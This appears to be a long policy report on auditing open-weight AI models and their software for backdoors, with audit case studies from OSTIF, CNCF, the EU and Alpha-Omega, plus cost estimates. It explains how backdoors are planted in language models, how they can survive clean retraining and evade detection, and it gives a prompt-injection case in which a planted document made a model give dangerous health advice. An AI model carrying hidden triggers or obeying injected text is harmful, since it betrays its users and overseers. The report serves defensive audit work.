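The two u's cancel, so the answer should still be x + y. But the program never receives x and y together, and the numbers it does receive are random, so it will probably handle them correctly. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. Someone who planted an error for one particular x and y can no longer control the result, even if the user doesn't know the error is there.

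The 2024 paper extends this idea to some machine-learning tasks and proves that the repaired model behaves essentially like a clean one. The user doesn't need the weights or any assumptions about the model, but the correct answers have to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as one close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Credit scoring might come close to this, but writing code or answering medical questions does not, and nobody has shown how to split such requests into random pieces that still add up to the right answer. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work on real models.

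The 2022 paper had suggested a simpler defense, adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the user knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who expects the noise can choose a trigger that makes a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near the one that matters, so averaging doesn't help.

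The obvious way to treat a backdoored language model is to train it further on clean data. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, the backdoor slowly weakened, but by different amounts in the three versions they compared. A determined attacker can also prepare for clean training. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers and does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. Clean training may still be worth doing, but an auditor could not certify that it had removed a backdoor.

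### Bad behaviour without a clear trigger

The backdoors discussed so far switch a model between two distinct behaviours. Suppose instead that a model writes insecure code for 8% of requests in general and 12% of requests about one country's power grid. No secret phrase triggers the insecure code, and most of the answers about the power grid are secure.

An auditor would struggle even to detect the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 880 programs from each group and a reliable way to judge whether each was secure. If the auditor compared 100 topics this way, about five would appear different by chance.

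A real difference could still have several explanations. The developer may have trained the model to write bad code for that country, which would be sabotage. The model may have accidentally learned from poor public code on the subject. Or the developer may have trained it to follow a policy of avoiding certain political topics, and that training may have made its work on related topics worse. All three could produce the same output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly says that either malicious activity or "benign failures" could cause behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

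Small amounts of training can have strange side effects, which makes it even harder to infer a motive. Schneier, in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes a study in which researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers also trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography but were individually harmless, such as a liking for Wagner. That model took on a Hitler persona and became harmful in many other ways. A developer could cause something like the first result by mistake, while an attacker could use the second method on purpose. An auditor who saw only the finished model might not be able to tell which had happened.

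This problem comes up most often with Chinese models. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B, politically sensitive topics ranked first. This is probably a result of policy, since Alibaba may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, but their test could not confirm this. F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warns that Chinese open-weight models may include specific fine-tuning "for reasons that may be opaque", and adds that models from other countries have security limitations too. The reasons behind a Western developer's fine-tuning are often just as hard to find out, so a fair audit would run the same comparisons on every model.

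The auditor should report what the model did, under what conditions, how often, and compared with what. It should not call the behaviour sabotage unless it has evidence from outside the model, such as the developer's records. Whatever the motive, the user mostly needs to know that the code is insecure. A law could require the developer to fix or disclose such behaviour without proof of intent.

### Evidence that would help

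An auditor with access to the training data could search it for phrases that repeatedly come before unusual text. The defender has some advantage because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them. But a search for suspicious documents could miss 90 facts that are each harmless on their own. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model to respond to a prompt that never appears in its training data. A dishonest developer could also give the auditor a cleaned copy of the data.

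Training logs that record the hash of each data file, the program, the random numbers and regular saved copies of the weights would make that deception harder. An auditor could repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it led to roughly the next saved copy. In principle, a developer could go further and prove mathematically that it ran the training correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and that somebody has to guarantee that the random numbers were really random. The proof would also show only that the developer followed the stated procedure. If the developer designed the procedure and chose the data, the backdoor could be in either.

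Comparing a new version of a model with an earlier one that the auditor trusts narrows the search to what has changed. If only ten neurons differ, as in Papailiopoulos's experiment, the auditor knows where to look. After a full round of further training, nearly every weight will differ, so the comparison helps much less. The result also depends on whether the earlier version was trustworthy.

A company that records what its model receives and does in use may have evidence that the auditor lacked, because an attacker must eventually supply the trigger or wait for a user to do so. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filtering inputs, checking outputs, restricting access and keeping people involved, because checks before deployment can't eliminate every problem. Restricting access may be the most useful of these, since a model that can't reach passwords or the internet can't leak the passwords, whatever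 its trigger. The records would also be useful after an attack, since Kaneko's result suggests that a defender with enough examples of triggered inputs could work out the rule behind a backdoor planted by poisoning. A mandatory scheme should therefore give companies a way to send those examples to the auditor.

### What an auditor could sign

No auditor could honestly sign a statement that a model is "free of backdoors". "We found no evidence of backdoors" is true but nearly worthless, because somebody who hardly looked could write the same. A defensible statement would say what the auditor tested, how well the test works, and what it did not cover. With made-up numbers, it might read:

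> In March 2027 we tested the files listed in the attached manifest. In trials on other models of similar size and design, our method found 52 of 60 backdoors with fixed triggers and 4 of 20 with triggers based on meaning. It wrongly flagged 2 of 60 clean models. It did not flag this model. We did not have the training data, and we did not test compressed or further-trained versions. The model may contain a backdoor that our method cannot detect.

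The trial results are the most important part, because they let readers judge how strongly a clean result counts against the type of backdoor that worries them. An independent body should run the trials, or at least supply the backdoored models, since detection rates tend to fall when someone other than a method's inventor tests it. The statement should not include a figure like the 0.02% in the example above, because it depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows, and readers would probably take it for a measurement.

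The auditor should be equally careful if the method flags the model. In the example of 500 models, most flagged models have no backdoor, so a flag alone does not justify reporting that the model contains one. The auditor should first try to reproduce the behaviour and then describe it: "The model added the following code in 48 of 50 attempts when the request mentioned the Linux kernel, and in none of 50 attempts when it did not. We do not know why." The developer can check that claim and respond to it, and users can decide whether to stop using the model in the meantime.

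## What open-source software audit programmes did and found

Independent experts have audited open-source software for much longer than anyone has audited open models. Their record is a fair guide to what mandatory audits could find in the files, libraries and loaders around a model, but a poorer guide to what they could find in the weights.

### How OSTIF runs an audit

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a small American non-profit, arranges audits that security firms carry out. It started in 2015 by offering bug bounties but soon gave them up. Its founder, Derek Zimmer, explains on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2025) that worthless reports overwhelmed projects with few security resources. Some people who found a flaw in one library also tried to claim a reward from every project that used it.

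An OSTIF audit now goes roughly like this:

1. **Scoping.** OSTIF, the maintainers and whoever is paying agree which parts to examine. Some projects have millions of lines of code, so the budget often covers only the riskiest ones. In a 2025 audit of Bitcoin Core, for example, the auditors concentrated on the code that talks to other computers on the network.
2. **Choosing a firm.** Several vetted firms bid. OSTIF advises against simply taking the cheapest or most expensive, and looks for people who know that kind of software and want to work on it.
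3. **Review and testing.** The auditors read code by hand and run automated tools. They often write a threat model, which describes who might attack the software and how, and may build fuzzers that the project can keep using.
4. **Private report.** The auditors tell the maintainers about flaws before anyone else. If the two sides disagree about how serious a flaw is, OSTIF mediates.
5. **Fixes.** The maintainers repair the flaws with the auditors' advice. If a repair needs a major redesign, Zimmer says, OSTIF won't publish the flaw just because 90 days have passed.
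6. **Publication.** The parties revise the report until all of them accept it, and then OSTIF publishes it.

Audits work best when the maintainers want to help. Amir Montazery, managing director of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), said on a podcast that one audit team lived a train ride away from the developers and that meeting them in person helped it find more significant flaws.

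Some developers would not want to help with a compulsory audit, and they could not have a veto over the report. They should be able to correct mistakes and publish a reply, but the auditor would need the final say on its contents and a deadline.

### What the audits found in 2025

OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Eight firms did the work, and 49 projects received a direct review, presumably including some whose reports were not yet public. The programme spent $2.8 million from ten funders, 13% of it on OSTIF's overhead.

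The table compares all of OSTIF's findings with those from its work for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running cloud services. The CNCF figures come from OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025*. The two sets overlap, though the report also describes an audit from December 2024.

| Severity | All findings | Share fixed | CNCF findings | Share fixed |
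|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 16 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Medium | 34 | 100% | 25 | 100% |
| Low or informational | 181 | 80% | 74 | 95% |
| Total | 231 | about 84% | 112 | about 97% |

The totals in the "share fixed" columns are calculated from the rows above them. The total for CNCF projects matches the 97% on OSTIF's website, but the total for all projects doesn't match the web summary, where OSTIF says that maintainers fixed over 98% of the 231 findings. That would leave at most four open, whereas the annual report implies about 36.

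In both accounts, maintainers fixed every flaw of medium severity or above, so the accounts differ only on minor ones. Maintainers may have fixed more of the minor flaws between the two counts, or the summary may include findings they chose not to fix. A public register of model audits would need to define "fixed" and date each figure.

The perfect repair rate for serious flaws is less impressive because OSTIF gives maintainers time to fix flaws before it publishes. A published audit will therefore seldom contain an unfixed critical flaw. The projects also agreed to take part, and a developer legally required to undergo an audit might fix less.

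These figures also don't measure how much safer the software became. Montazery says that some audits removed whole classes of bugs and may have prevented future problems, but that this is hard to measure. His evidence is mostly feedback from the projects. A better test would compare later vulnerabilities in audited projects with those in similar unaudited projects. Even that would be difficult, because an audited project may attract more people looking for flaws.

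### An audit as the price of promotion

CNCF's programme is the nearest precedent for mandatory audits. CNCF began arranging third-party audits in 2018, according to Security Boulevard's *CNCF-led open source Kubernetes security audit reveals 37 flaws in Kubernetes cluster* (2019), and later required them for active projects to reach the graduated level, which is above sandbox and incubating. Cormack, then a security engineer at Docker, writes in *Inside the CNCF Project Security Reviews* that a project had to complete an independent audit, publish the results and deal with any critical vulnerabilities before it could graduate. Cormack adds that CNCF offered to pay for the audit, even for sandbox projects.

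The current checklist, CNCF's *$PROJECT Graduation Due Diligence*, still requires a third-party security review. Findings of moderate or low severity need only a plan or an entry in a tracking system. The audit is one of dozens of items. A project must also have maintainers from at least two organisations and show that independent users rely on it, and two-thirds of CNCF's technical committee must vote for promotion. CNCF says moving up a level can take 5 to 15 months.

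Under the rule, OSTIF has audited 33 CNCF projects in four years, of which 20 have graduated and 13 are incubating. CNCF didn't need legal power to achieve this because it had something projects wanted and it paid for the audits.

A law requiring audits of models would be harsher than CNCF's rule, because a CNCF project that refuses an audit just stays at its present level and people can still download it. CNCF projects also choose when to apply for a higher level, whereas a developer would come under the law because other people had downloaded its model. A site that hosts models could follow CNCF's approach more closely by reserving a badge or a prominent place in search results for audited models.

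CNCF's graduation checklist doesn't require projects to be audited again later, a gap that a law on models should avoid. When someone questioned the value of the original proposal, CNCF's *Add a requirement regarding security audits*, the reply was that an audit ensures a project's process for handling security reports works "at one point in time".

Some projects still get a second audit. Notary, which signs and verifies software packages, had an OSTIF audit in spring 2023. The auditors reported seven findings, and the maintainers fixed all of them before publication that July. CNCF's *Notary Project completes its second audit* (2025) describes a later audit in which a different firm examined only Notary's new features. That firm reported 11 findings, of which nine were informational, one was low severity and one was medium.

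OSTIF's *2024 Independent Security Audit Impact Report* (2024) presents Notary as evidence that projects become more secure after a first audit. That may be true, but the results of the two audits are hard to compare because the second firm examined different code. The case is more useful as an example of how to audit changes without repeating the whole audit.

CNCF's early audit of Prometheus, a monitoring program, was an expensive failure. The maintainers said that security should mostly be handled by other layers of the system, and they dismissed one alert from the auditor, the German firm Cure53, as expected behaviour. According to Cormack, the only real outcome was a change to the documentation, and auditing without prior agreement on scope was "essentially a waste of money and time".

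The dispute about Keras's safe mode suggests that the same argument is likely over models. A regulator would have to settle such questions before the audit began, because the developer might have strong reason to argue for a narrow scope.

### The EU's audits and bug bounties

The EU's Free and Open Source Software Audit (FOSSA) began after researchers in 2014 found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Two members of the European Parliament, Felix Reda and Max Andersson, obtained €1 million for a pilot. The money paid for an inventory and a method of reviewing code as well as audits.

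To choose what to audit, the European Commission listed 46,243 pieces of software in its own systems, of which 8,226 were open source, and ranked the open-source ones by how widely its staff used them and how much harm a flaw could do. It then held a public vote, which drew almost 3,300 answers, according to the European Commission's *Project-End Report* (2016). The top choices were KeePass, a password manager, and Apache HTTP Server, which runs websites. The Commission also devised 34 measures of whether a project could sustain itself, but many projects did not record the necessary data. A regulator that used an elaborate formula to choose AI models would probably also find that data was missing.

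The audits found little. Reviewers read 61,286 lines of Apache's code, about a fifth of the total, and reported seven problems. Reda says that neither audit found a critical vulnerability, and KeePass's developer was pleased with the improvements that followed.

Apache was less enthusiastic. In *Feedback from The Apache Software Foundation on the Free and Open Source*, van Gulik (2016) writes that the contractor's first draft contained many false positives and focused heavily on obscure build tools, so Apache had to help improve it. Van Gulik argues that giving volunteers the output of automated tools usually makes software less secure, because false alarms take up time they could have spent on known faults. In *EU-FOSSA Pilot Project Lessons Learned* (2018), the European Commission itself doubted whether its contractors were specialists in code review and recommended further testing of Apache.

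For the second phase, the EU adopted bug bounties, which OSTIF had just moved away from. By May 2019, people had reported 474 bugs and the programme had accepted 131 (28%), of which 15 were high or critical, according to Przybyszewski (2019). The European Commission's *EU-FOSSA 2* (2020) reports that, by the end, fifteen bounty programmes had found 200 bugs and paid over €200,000 in rewards. One of the bugs had been in the remote-login program PuTTY for 20 years. The whole phase had a budget of €2 million, according to TechRadar's *EU to fund bug bounty program for top open-source software*.

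The EU and OSTIF may both have been right. A bounty can find old bugs that a short audit would miss, but it also brings in mistaken reports that somebody has to read. A large project with paid staff can do that, but a single volunteer often can't.

FOSSA ended in 2020, without the permanent place in the EU budget that Reda had wanted. The bounties have lasted better than the audits. In October 2025 the bounty company YesWeHack (2025) announced a four-year contract with the Commission worth up to €7.68 million. An annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) also refers to a list of critical dependencies and a fund-like "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to support them. If the instrument works as its name suggests, it would meet van Gulik's main request, for long-term help with maintenance.

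### German and industry programmes

Germany's federally funded Sovereign Tech Agency aims its audits at projects that lack support, whether or not they are well known. It works with OSTIF, partly through the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software. Together they arranged six audits in 2024, according to OSTIF's *2024*. Tara Tarakiyee, a technologist at the agency, says it values the tools and practices an audit leaves behind as well as the immediate fixes.

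Alpha-Omega, an industry-funded programme connected with OpenSSF, is the one that comes closest to AI models. In late 2024 it paid the security firm Ada Logics to examine 25 popular open-source AI projects, including Transformers, safetensors, llama.cpp and Ollama. Korczynski and Korczynski, who work for the firm, chose them by popularity, activity and relevance. They spent four hours reading each project's code and also looked at how its developers worked:

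| What the reviewers checked | Result among 25 projects |
|---|---|
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 had some, and 5 had at least 100 |
| Automated search of the code for security flaws | 19 did not use it |
| Instructions for reporting a vulnerability | 16 had none |
| Consistent review of all proposed changes | None managed it over longer periods |
| Checks on the origin or integrity of outside data | None had any |

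They also found ten flaws specific to AI. Setting up a continuously running fuzzer in one project was probably the best use of their time. It has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

Even so, this was closer to an inspection than a full audit. Four hours is very little for a large codebase, and many of the vulnerable libraries appeared only in example code. The reviewers also worked without the maintainers and did not say which project had which flaw, so Ollama users can't tell whether it had any of the ten flaws. But the quick checks showed where a deeper audit was needed. Twelve of the projects had reported no vulnerabilities in two years, but the reviewers found no sign that anyone had done security work on them, so the lack of reports may only mean that nobody had looked.

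In 2026 people from Alpha-Omega used Anthropic's AI model Mythos to scan two Apache projects, and the Apache Software Foundation found the results specific and well reasoned enough to be useful. The foundation has since begun scanning more of its projects with money from Anthropic, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. Van Gulik's objection to automated reports may therefore be weaker than it was in 2016, though somebody still has to fix the problems the scans find.

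### Whether popular software needs audits most

Van Gulik raises another objection that applies directly to a rule based on downloads. By the time software is popular enough for a government to choose it, large companies have probably tested it and security vendors have tried their tools on it. The remaining flaws are hard to find and expensive to fix. The modest results from Apache and KeePass fit this argument.

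Montazery's experience suggests otherwise. He was shocked to find that some well-known projects needed at least as much help as smaller ones, because they received so many reports and had large backlogs of bugs. The AI projects are an even clearer exception, because many had gained tens of thousands of GitHub followers within months, too quickly for the slow scrutiny that van Gulik describes.

Popular models probably resemble the AI projects more than they resemble Apache, at least soon after release. Popularity is still a good reason to audit a model, since a flaw would harm more people, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone has already checked it.

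### What an audit would have missed in xz Utils

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Two recent releases contained a backdoor that would have let someone with a secret key take control of certain servers. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions of Debian or Red Hat that many servers run.

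The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, was one of the project's maintainers. Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years and gradually gained the original maintainer's trust. Jia Tan hid the malicious program in files that looked like ordinary test data. Those files were in the public source code, but the complete script that built their contents into the library was only in the packages Jia Tan released.

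A periodic audit could easily have missed this. The first bad release came out in February 2024, so the project would probably have passed an audit the month before. An auditor who read only the public source after that date would have seen odd test files but not the script that made them dangerous.

The way OSTIF works might even have helped the attacker. Its auditors rely on maintainers to explain the code and help decide what to examine, which is sensible when the maintainers are honest. In an audit of xz, Jia Tan would have been one of those maintainers. A maintainer can also undermine the tools that auditors leave behind. In 2023 Jia Tan got OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, to test xz without a feature that the backdoor later used.

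Building the software from its public source on an independent machine and comparing the result with the release would have made the attack harder. So would requiring a second maintainer to approve every change, although that wouldn't have covered a script that was only in the release. The popular AI projects in the Alpha-Omega review didn't consistently review all their changes, so a patient attacker could try the same attack on them.

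Model auditors can avoid part of the problem by examining the exact files that users download. But they can't check the weights against their source without repeating the training, which is rarely practical.

### How far the comparison with software holds

Auditors can scope, read, test and report on the human-readable parts of a model repository, such as Python code, chat templates and loaders, much as OSTIF's firms do with other software. This work may even be easier to standardise than other software audits, because most model repositories contain the same few types of file and many share the same code. OSTIF, quoted by OpenSSF, says that each software project is unique, "making standardization of audits difficult".

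The comparison is much weaker for weights, partly because an auditor may be unable to explain a flaw in them. Van Gulik wants a report to explain why something is vulnerable and how an attacker could exploit it. A software auditor can usually point to a line of code, but someone testing weights may have only a strange answer from the model or an unusual pattern of activations.

One of the ten flaws Korczynski and Korczynski found was in an application that answers questions about documents a user uploads. They put harmful text in a document, which made the language model give dangerous health advice and ignore other documents. They could demonstrate the harm, but they could not find a line of code that caused it and knew of no mechanism that would prevent it.

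Repairs differ even more. A software maintainer can often change a few lines, run the tests and publish a new version. The developer of a backdoored model might have to find the poisoned data, restore a copy of the weights saved before the model was trained on it, and retrain from there. Further training on clean data is cheaper, but Souly and colleagues found it unreliable. Either way, the repaired model may answer thousands of unrelated questions differently, so its users would have to repeat their own tests.

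People who had already built on the model would have even more work. Developers who use a flawed library can often just install the corrected version. A fine-tuned copy of a model has its own altered weights, so its maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model, which many hobbyists would not bother to do.

OSTIF's 100% repair rate for serious flaws is a poor guide to how often flaws in model weights would be fixed. Some developers could not afford to retrain their models, and an auditor can't supply a patch. In those cases, the realistic outcomes are issuing a public warning, limiting what the model can access, or removing its files from the hosting site.

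## What auditing the most-used models would cost

OSTIF publishes some of its prices. Amazon Web Services paid an average of $74,000 each for ten audits in 2022 and 2023. OSTIF says these audits uncovered 19 critical or high-severity flaws, which were then fixed. *Improving Security Posture of Critical Open Source Projects* (Montazery, 2024) gives the same average for OSTIF's engagements in general.

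More recent prices have to be estimated from total spending. OSTIF spent $2.8 million in 2025, or about $57,000 for each of the 49 projects reviewed and $117,000 for each of the 24 audits published. The true average is probably between these figures, since some of the money presumably went to audits not yet published. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency spent about $777,000 on at least eight projects over 2023 and 2024, an average of at most $97,000 per project.

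The simplest scheme would buy one full audit for every model on the list:

| Models | At $57,000 each | At $74,000 each | At $117,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.7 million | $7.4 million | $11.7 million |
| 500 | $28.5 million | $37 million | $58.5 million |
| 2,875 | $164 million | $213 million | $336 million |

The last row is the pooled list of models that accounted for about half of all downloads over five years.

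A law could also raise the price of audits. OSTIF says that competition between its vetted firms keeps prices down, but firms with more compulsory work than they can handle would have little reason to bid low. Growing demand has already raised computing prices. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the one-year contract price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

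### Why one audit per model is the wrong design

Most of the 500 audits would cover the same few shared libraries. Only 1.74% of the models on Hugging Face have custom code, so an auditor who had already reviewed the libraries would often have little left to review. A $74,000 audit could also miss a backdoor in the model.

A cheaper design would split the work into four layers. Automated checks would cover every model's files. Experts would audit each shared library once, read the custom code in models that include it, and test selected base models for backdoors. The costs of the first three layers are fairly easy to estimate from the prices and workloads of software audits. Pricing the backdoor tests requires an estimate of computing time.

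### Computing time for backdoor tests

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) gives unusually detailed run times for a search that reconstructs triggers. The program first tries every English token in the model's vocabulary, about 41,000 for Qwen3, and measures how much longer each makes the answers. It keeps the ten best, extends them by one token, and repeats. If the first pass takes time T, reaching a trigger of J tokens takes about

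T + 10T × (2 + 3 + … + J),

which is 51T for a three-token trigger. The auditor also has to set the threshold for a suspicious result. The paper does this by making five clean and five deliberately backdoored copies of the model and searching each, which takes another 210T. Calibration therefore takes about four-fifths of the search time, not counting the time to train the copies.

On one Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, T was 7 to 10 minutes for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For a model 20 times as large, with 12 billion parameters, T was about twice as long, at 15 to 20 minutes.

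H100 rental prices should give a safe upper estimate of the A100's cost. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page from a company that sells GPU rentals, lists a median H100 rate near $3.39 an hour and a high of about $12.29. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025) lists Amazon's reserved blocks at $5.97.

| Model | What the run includes | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.39 | Cost at $12.29 |
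|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Search and calibration | 30–44 | $103–$147 | $374–$535 |
| Gemma3-12B | Search and calibration | 65–87 | $221–$295 | $802–$1,069 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | One search, no calibration | up to 16 | up to $54 | up to $197 |

The last row comes from *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a post on zxsimon's personal blog about a contest in which the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find backdoors in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3. One search took under an hour on a rented machine. The post does not give the number of chips. The table assumes 16 H100s because the weights would not fit in the memory of eight.

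The contestants could start that search only once they had a suspected output to look for, which they found mainly by comparing the altered model's weights with the original's. An auditor checking an original developer's new model would have no unaltered version to compare it with. The contestants were also unsure that they had found the real triggers, and felt fairly confident about only one of the three models. The low price of a single run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a reliable answer.

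Checking that a test works on very large models would cost far more than running it. Jane Street apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant the three backdoors, or about $22,600 per model at the median rental price. At that rate, producing the 80 backdoored models in the earlier sample auditor's statement would cost $1.8 million for one very large design. Cheaper ways of planting backdoors would reduce that cost, but somebody would still have to pay for the trials.

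The searches in the first two rows look for only one kind of misbehaviour, unusually long answers. A budget might allow about $3,000 to search a small or medium model for ten kinds, and about $5,400 to run 100 searches on a very large one. Both allowances are guesses, but computing will not be the main expense even if they are several times too low.

### False alarms cost more than computing

The search for long answers found at least eight of every ten backdoored models in each test, but it also flagged 13 of the 80 clean ones (16%). If an auditor ran ten checks with that false-alarm rate on a clean model, and the checks' errors were independent, there would be an 83% chance of at least one false alarm, and someone would have to investigate each alarm.

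Cheaper tests can make this worse. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on small models that sort text into categories. On Qwen3-0.6B, the methods took from 8 minutes to about 23 hours, which would cost from 45 cents to $79 at the median rental price. In tests on two other models, the 8-minute method wrongly flagged seven of ten clean copies of one and nine of ten of the other. The paper's own 20-minute method was nearly as accurate as its 23-hour one, though the slower version also reconstructs the trigger, which would help whoever investigates the result.

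Skilled people also have to set up these tests and interpret the output. Reese and colleagues warn that reconstructing triggers often takes careful tuning, which makes it harder to do at scale. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts, the only relevant one ranked second for suspicion, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor would have had to recognise it.

### An estimate for 500 models

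The layered estimate needs an hourly price for an expert's time. In a 2026 talk, Montazery said that OSTIF's auditors had spent over 20,000 hours on close to 200 projects, or about 100 hours each. Dividing the $74,000 average by 100 hours gives $740 an hour. This figure is crude because the two averages cover different periods, and it includes more than the expert's pay.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
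|---|---|---|
| Automated file checks | One engineer and some computing | $200,000 |
| Expert check of every model | One hour each, for the chat template, list of libraries and manifest | $370,000 |
| Shared libraries | 25 audits at $74,000 | $1,850,000 |
| Custom code | 100 repositories, 16 hours each | $1,184,000 |
| Backdoor tests | 50 base models, 5 of them very large; 40 hours of expert time each, plus $162,000 for computing | $1,642,000 |
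| False alarms | 80 flags, 16 hours each | $947,000 |
| Repairs to libraries | 250 findings, each taking $1,600 of maintainers' time | $400,000 |
| Repeat audits | A quarter of the expert checks, library audits, code reviews and backdoor tests | $1,262,000 |
| Disputes | 25 models, 40 hours each | $740,000 |
| Administration | 13% of the total, as at OSTIF | $1,284,000 |
| Total | | about $9.9 million |

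This estimate is about a quarter of the $37 million for 500 separate audits, even though the $37 million leaves out backdoor tests, repeat audits and disputes. It assumes 25 libraries, the number of AI projects in the Alpha-Omega review. It also assumes 100 repositories with custom code, which is deliberately high, since the average for Hugging Face would give about nine. The 250 repairs assume about ten findings per library audit, as in OSTIF's 2025 audits. The hours for code review, backdoor tests, false alarms and disputes are guesses.

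Montazery also gives an average of $6,592 per bug fix or tool. This is about an eleventh of $74,000, so it is probably the cost of an audit divided by the number of results, not the price of a repair. Adding it for each repair would count the audit twice. The estimate may already count some administration twice, because OSTIF's audit price includes the work of running a programme. But a legal scheme would have further administrative costs, such as keeping a public register.

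The table also leaves out the cost of repairing weights. Retraining a large model could cost more than the whole scheme, and the developer might withdraw the model instead.

After the first 500 models, each extra model that didn't need a backdoor test would add about $3,100, before repeat audits and overheads. That figure includes an hour of checking and allows for a one-in-five chance that the model has custom code. Extending the list to 2,875 models would therefore add roughly $7.4 million, compared with $176 million if every extra model had its own full audit.

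### The assumption that matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Test all 500 models for backdoors instead of 50 | $40.9 million |
| Spend ten days on each false alarm instead of two | $14.2 million |
| Find custom code in 300 repositories instead of 100 | $13.3 million |
| Pay $117,000 for each library audit | $11.4 million |
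| Rent GPUs at the highest price | $10.5 million |
| Pay half as much for an hour of expert time | $6.7 million |

The number of models tested for backdoors affects the total cost far more than any other factor. If the law required a test for every model, the layered scheme would cost more than 500 separate code audits. Almost all of the increase would come from expert time and false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate from 16% to 5% would save about $7.5 million in that case, so research on more accurate tests could pay for itself quickly.

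A legislator who wants to control the cost should therefore decide which weights to test before negotiating audit prices. The number of derivatives and reports of critical use, discussed earlier, are reasonable criteria.

### Whether there are enough auditors

OSTIF reviewed 49 projects in 2025, and OSTIF (2025) says it managed 60 audits in 2024 with only six audit teams. Auditing 500 models would take about ten years at the 2025 rate and eight at the 2024 rate. OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025, which would imply about 21 years, but that is a poor measure of capacity because publication lags behind the work. Montazery thinks the organisation could reach close to 200 audits a year, which would shorten the time to two and a half years, though he was also making the case for more funding.

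The audits would require few full-time experts. If an audit takes 100 hours and an expert works 1,600 hours a year, about 31 people could do all 500 in a year. The layered design needs about 10,500 hours, or seven people. Those seven would have to cover everything from Python and video decoders to neural networks, so in practice the scheme would need more people working part-time.

Funding and administrative work probably limit OSTIF's output more than the supply of auditors does. Montazery says funding is scarce and funders usually choose the projects. He also calls the work of finding firms, comparing bids and arranging contracts "staggering", and OSTIF has a team of four. A standard contract for all 25 libraries would avoid some of this work.

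Experts in backdoor tests may be harder to find. The layered estimate includes fewer than 4,000 hours of their time, but testing all 500 models would take about 38,000 hours, or 24 full-time people. Few auditors are likely to have done such a test before, and the methods are still changing.

AI tools can help audit the code. In early 2026, Montazery said AI was doing more harm than good because it produced many false reports and lacked context about the project. Some later results are better, such as the mostly accurate reports that curl now receives. Newer tools also try to supply the missing context. *Mjolnir* (2026), which looks for flaws in firmware and chip designs, has one AI agent study the project before others read its source files. A separate agent challenges the findings, and another removes duplicates before anyone spends time on them.

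Estimates of what such an audit would cost vary widely. In *Is open source more secure at the current level of AI?*, Ritter (2026) quotes another member of a mailing list, who informally guessed that an AI audit of an average C project would cost a few hundred dollars. Ritter replied that the average open-source project has no income, so even that is too much without outside funding. Trent Brunson thinks companies might spend far more, $50,000 to $75,000, on a large codebase.

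If AI halved the cost of the library audits and custom-code reviews, the layered total would fall from $9.9 million to about $7.7 million, and the scheme would need about a quarter less expert time. The total would fall by less than half because people would still have to handle disputes, investigate suspicious weights and get repairs accepted. Repairs would also cost more if the AI tools found more flaws.

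### What else the money could buy

Some of the alternatives are much cheaper. The first three costs below are guesses, and the last two come from the layered estimate. None includes repeat work or administration.

| Use of the money | Assumption | Cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every upload | One engineer and some computing | $200,000 | Unsafe formats, attached data and suspicious templates |
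| Move stubborn models to safer formats | Six months of work on each of four libraries | $360,000 | Code hidden in pickle files |
| Sign releases and check them on loading | Help for 50 publishers and two engineers to change the loading software | $800,000 | Altered copies and stolen accounts |
| Audit shared libraries | 25 audits | $1.85 million | Flaws that affect many models |
| Test base models for backdoors | 50 models, including false alarms | $2.6 million | Some backdoors, mostly with fixed triggers |

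The first three together cost about $1.4 million, a seventh of the layered total. Even if they actually cost three times as much, they look like better value than auditing individual models. The four libraries are those whose harmless models PyTorch's restricted loader refused. The 50 publishers are the largest and account for about 80% of downloads.

A small budget should probably go first to these three measures, then to the shared libraries, and last to backdoor tests. The three measures do nothing about backdoors planted by a model's own developer. With $3 million, for example, a regulator could pay for them and about 20 library audits. It would have almost nothing left for testing weights, but the tests might improve before it could afford them.

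## Who could be required to commission an audit

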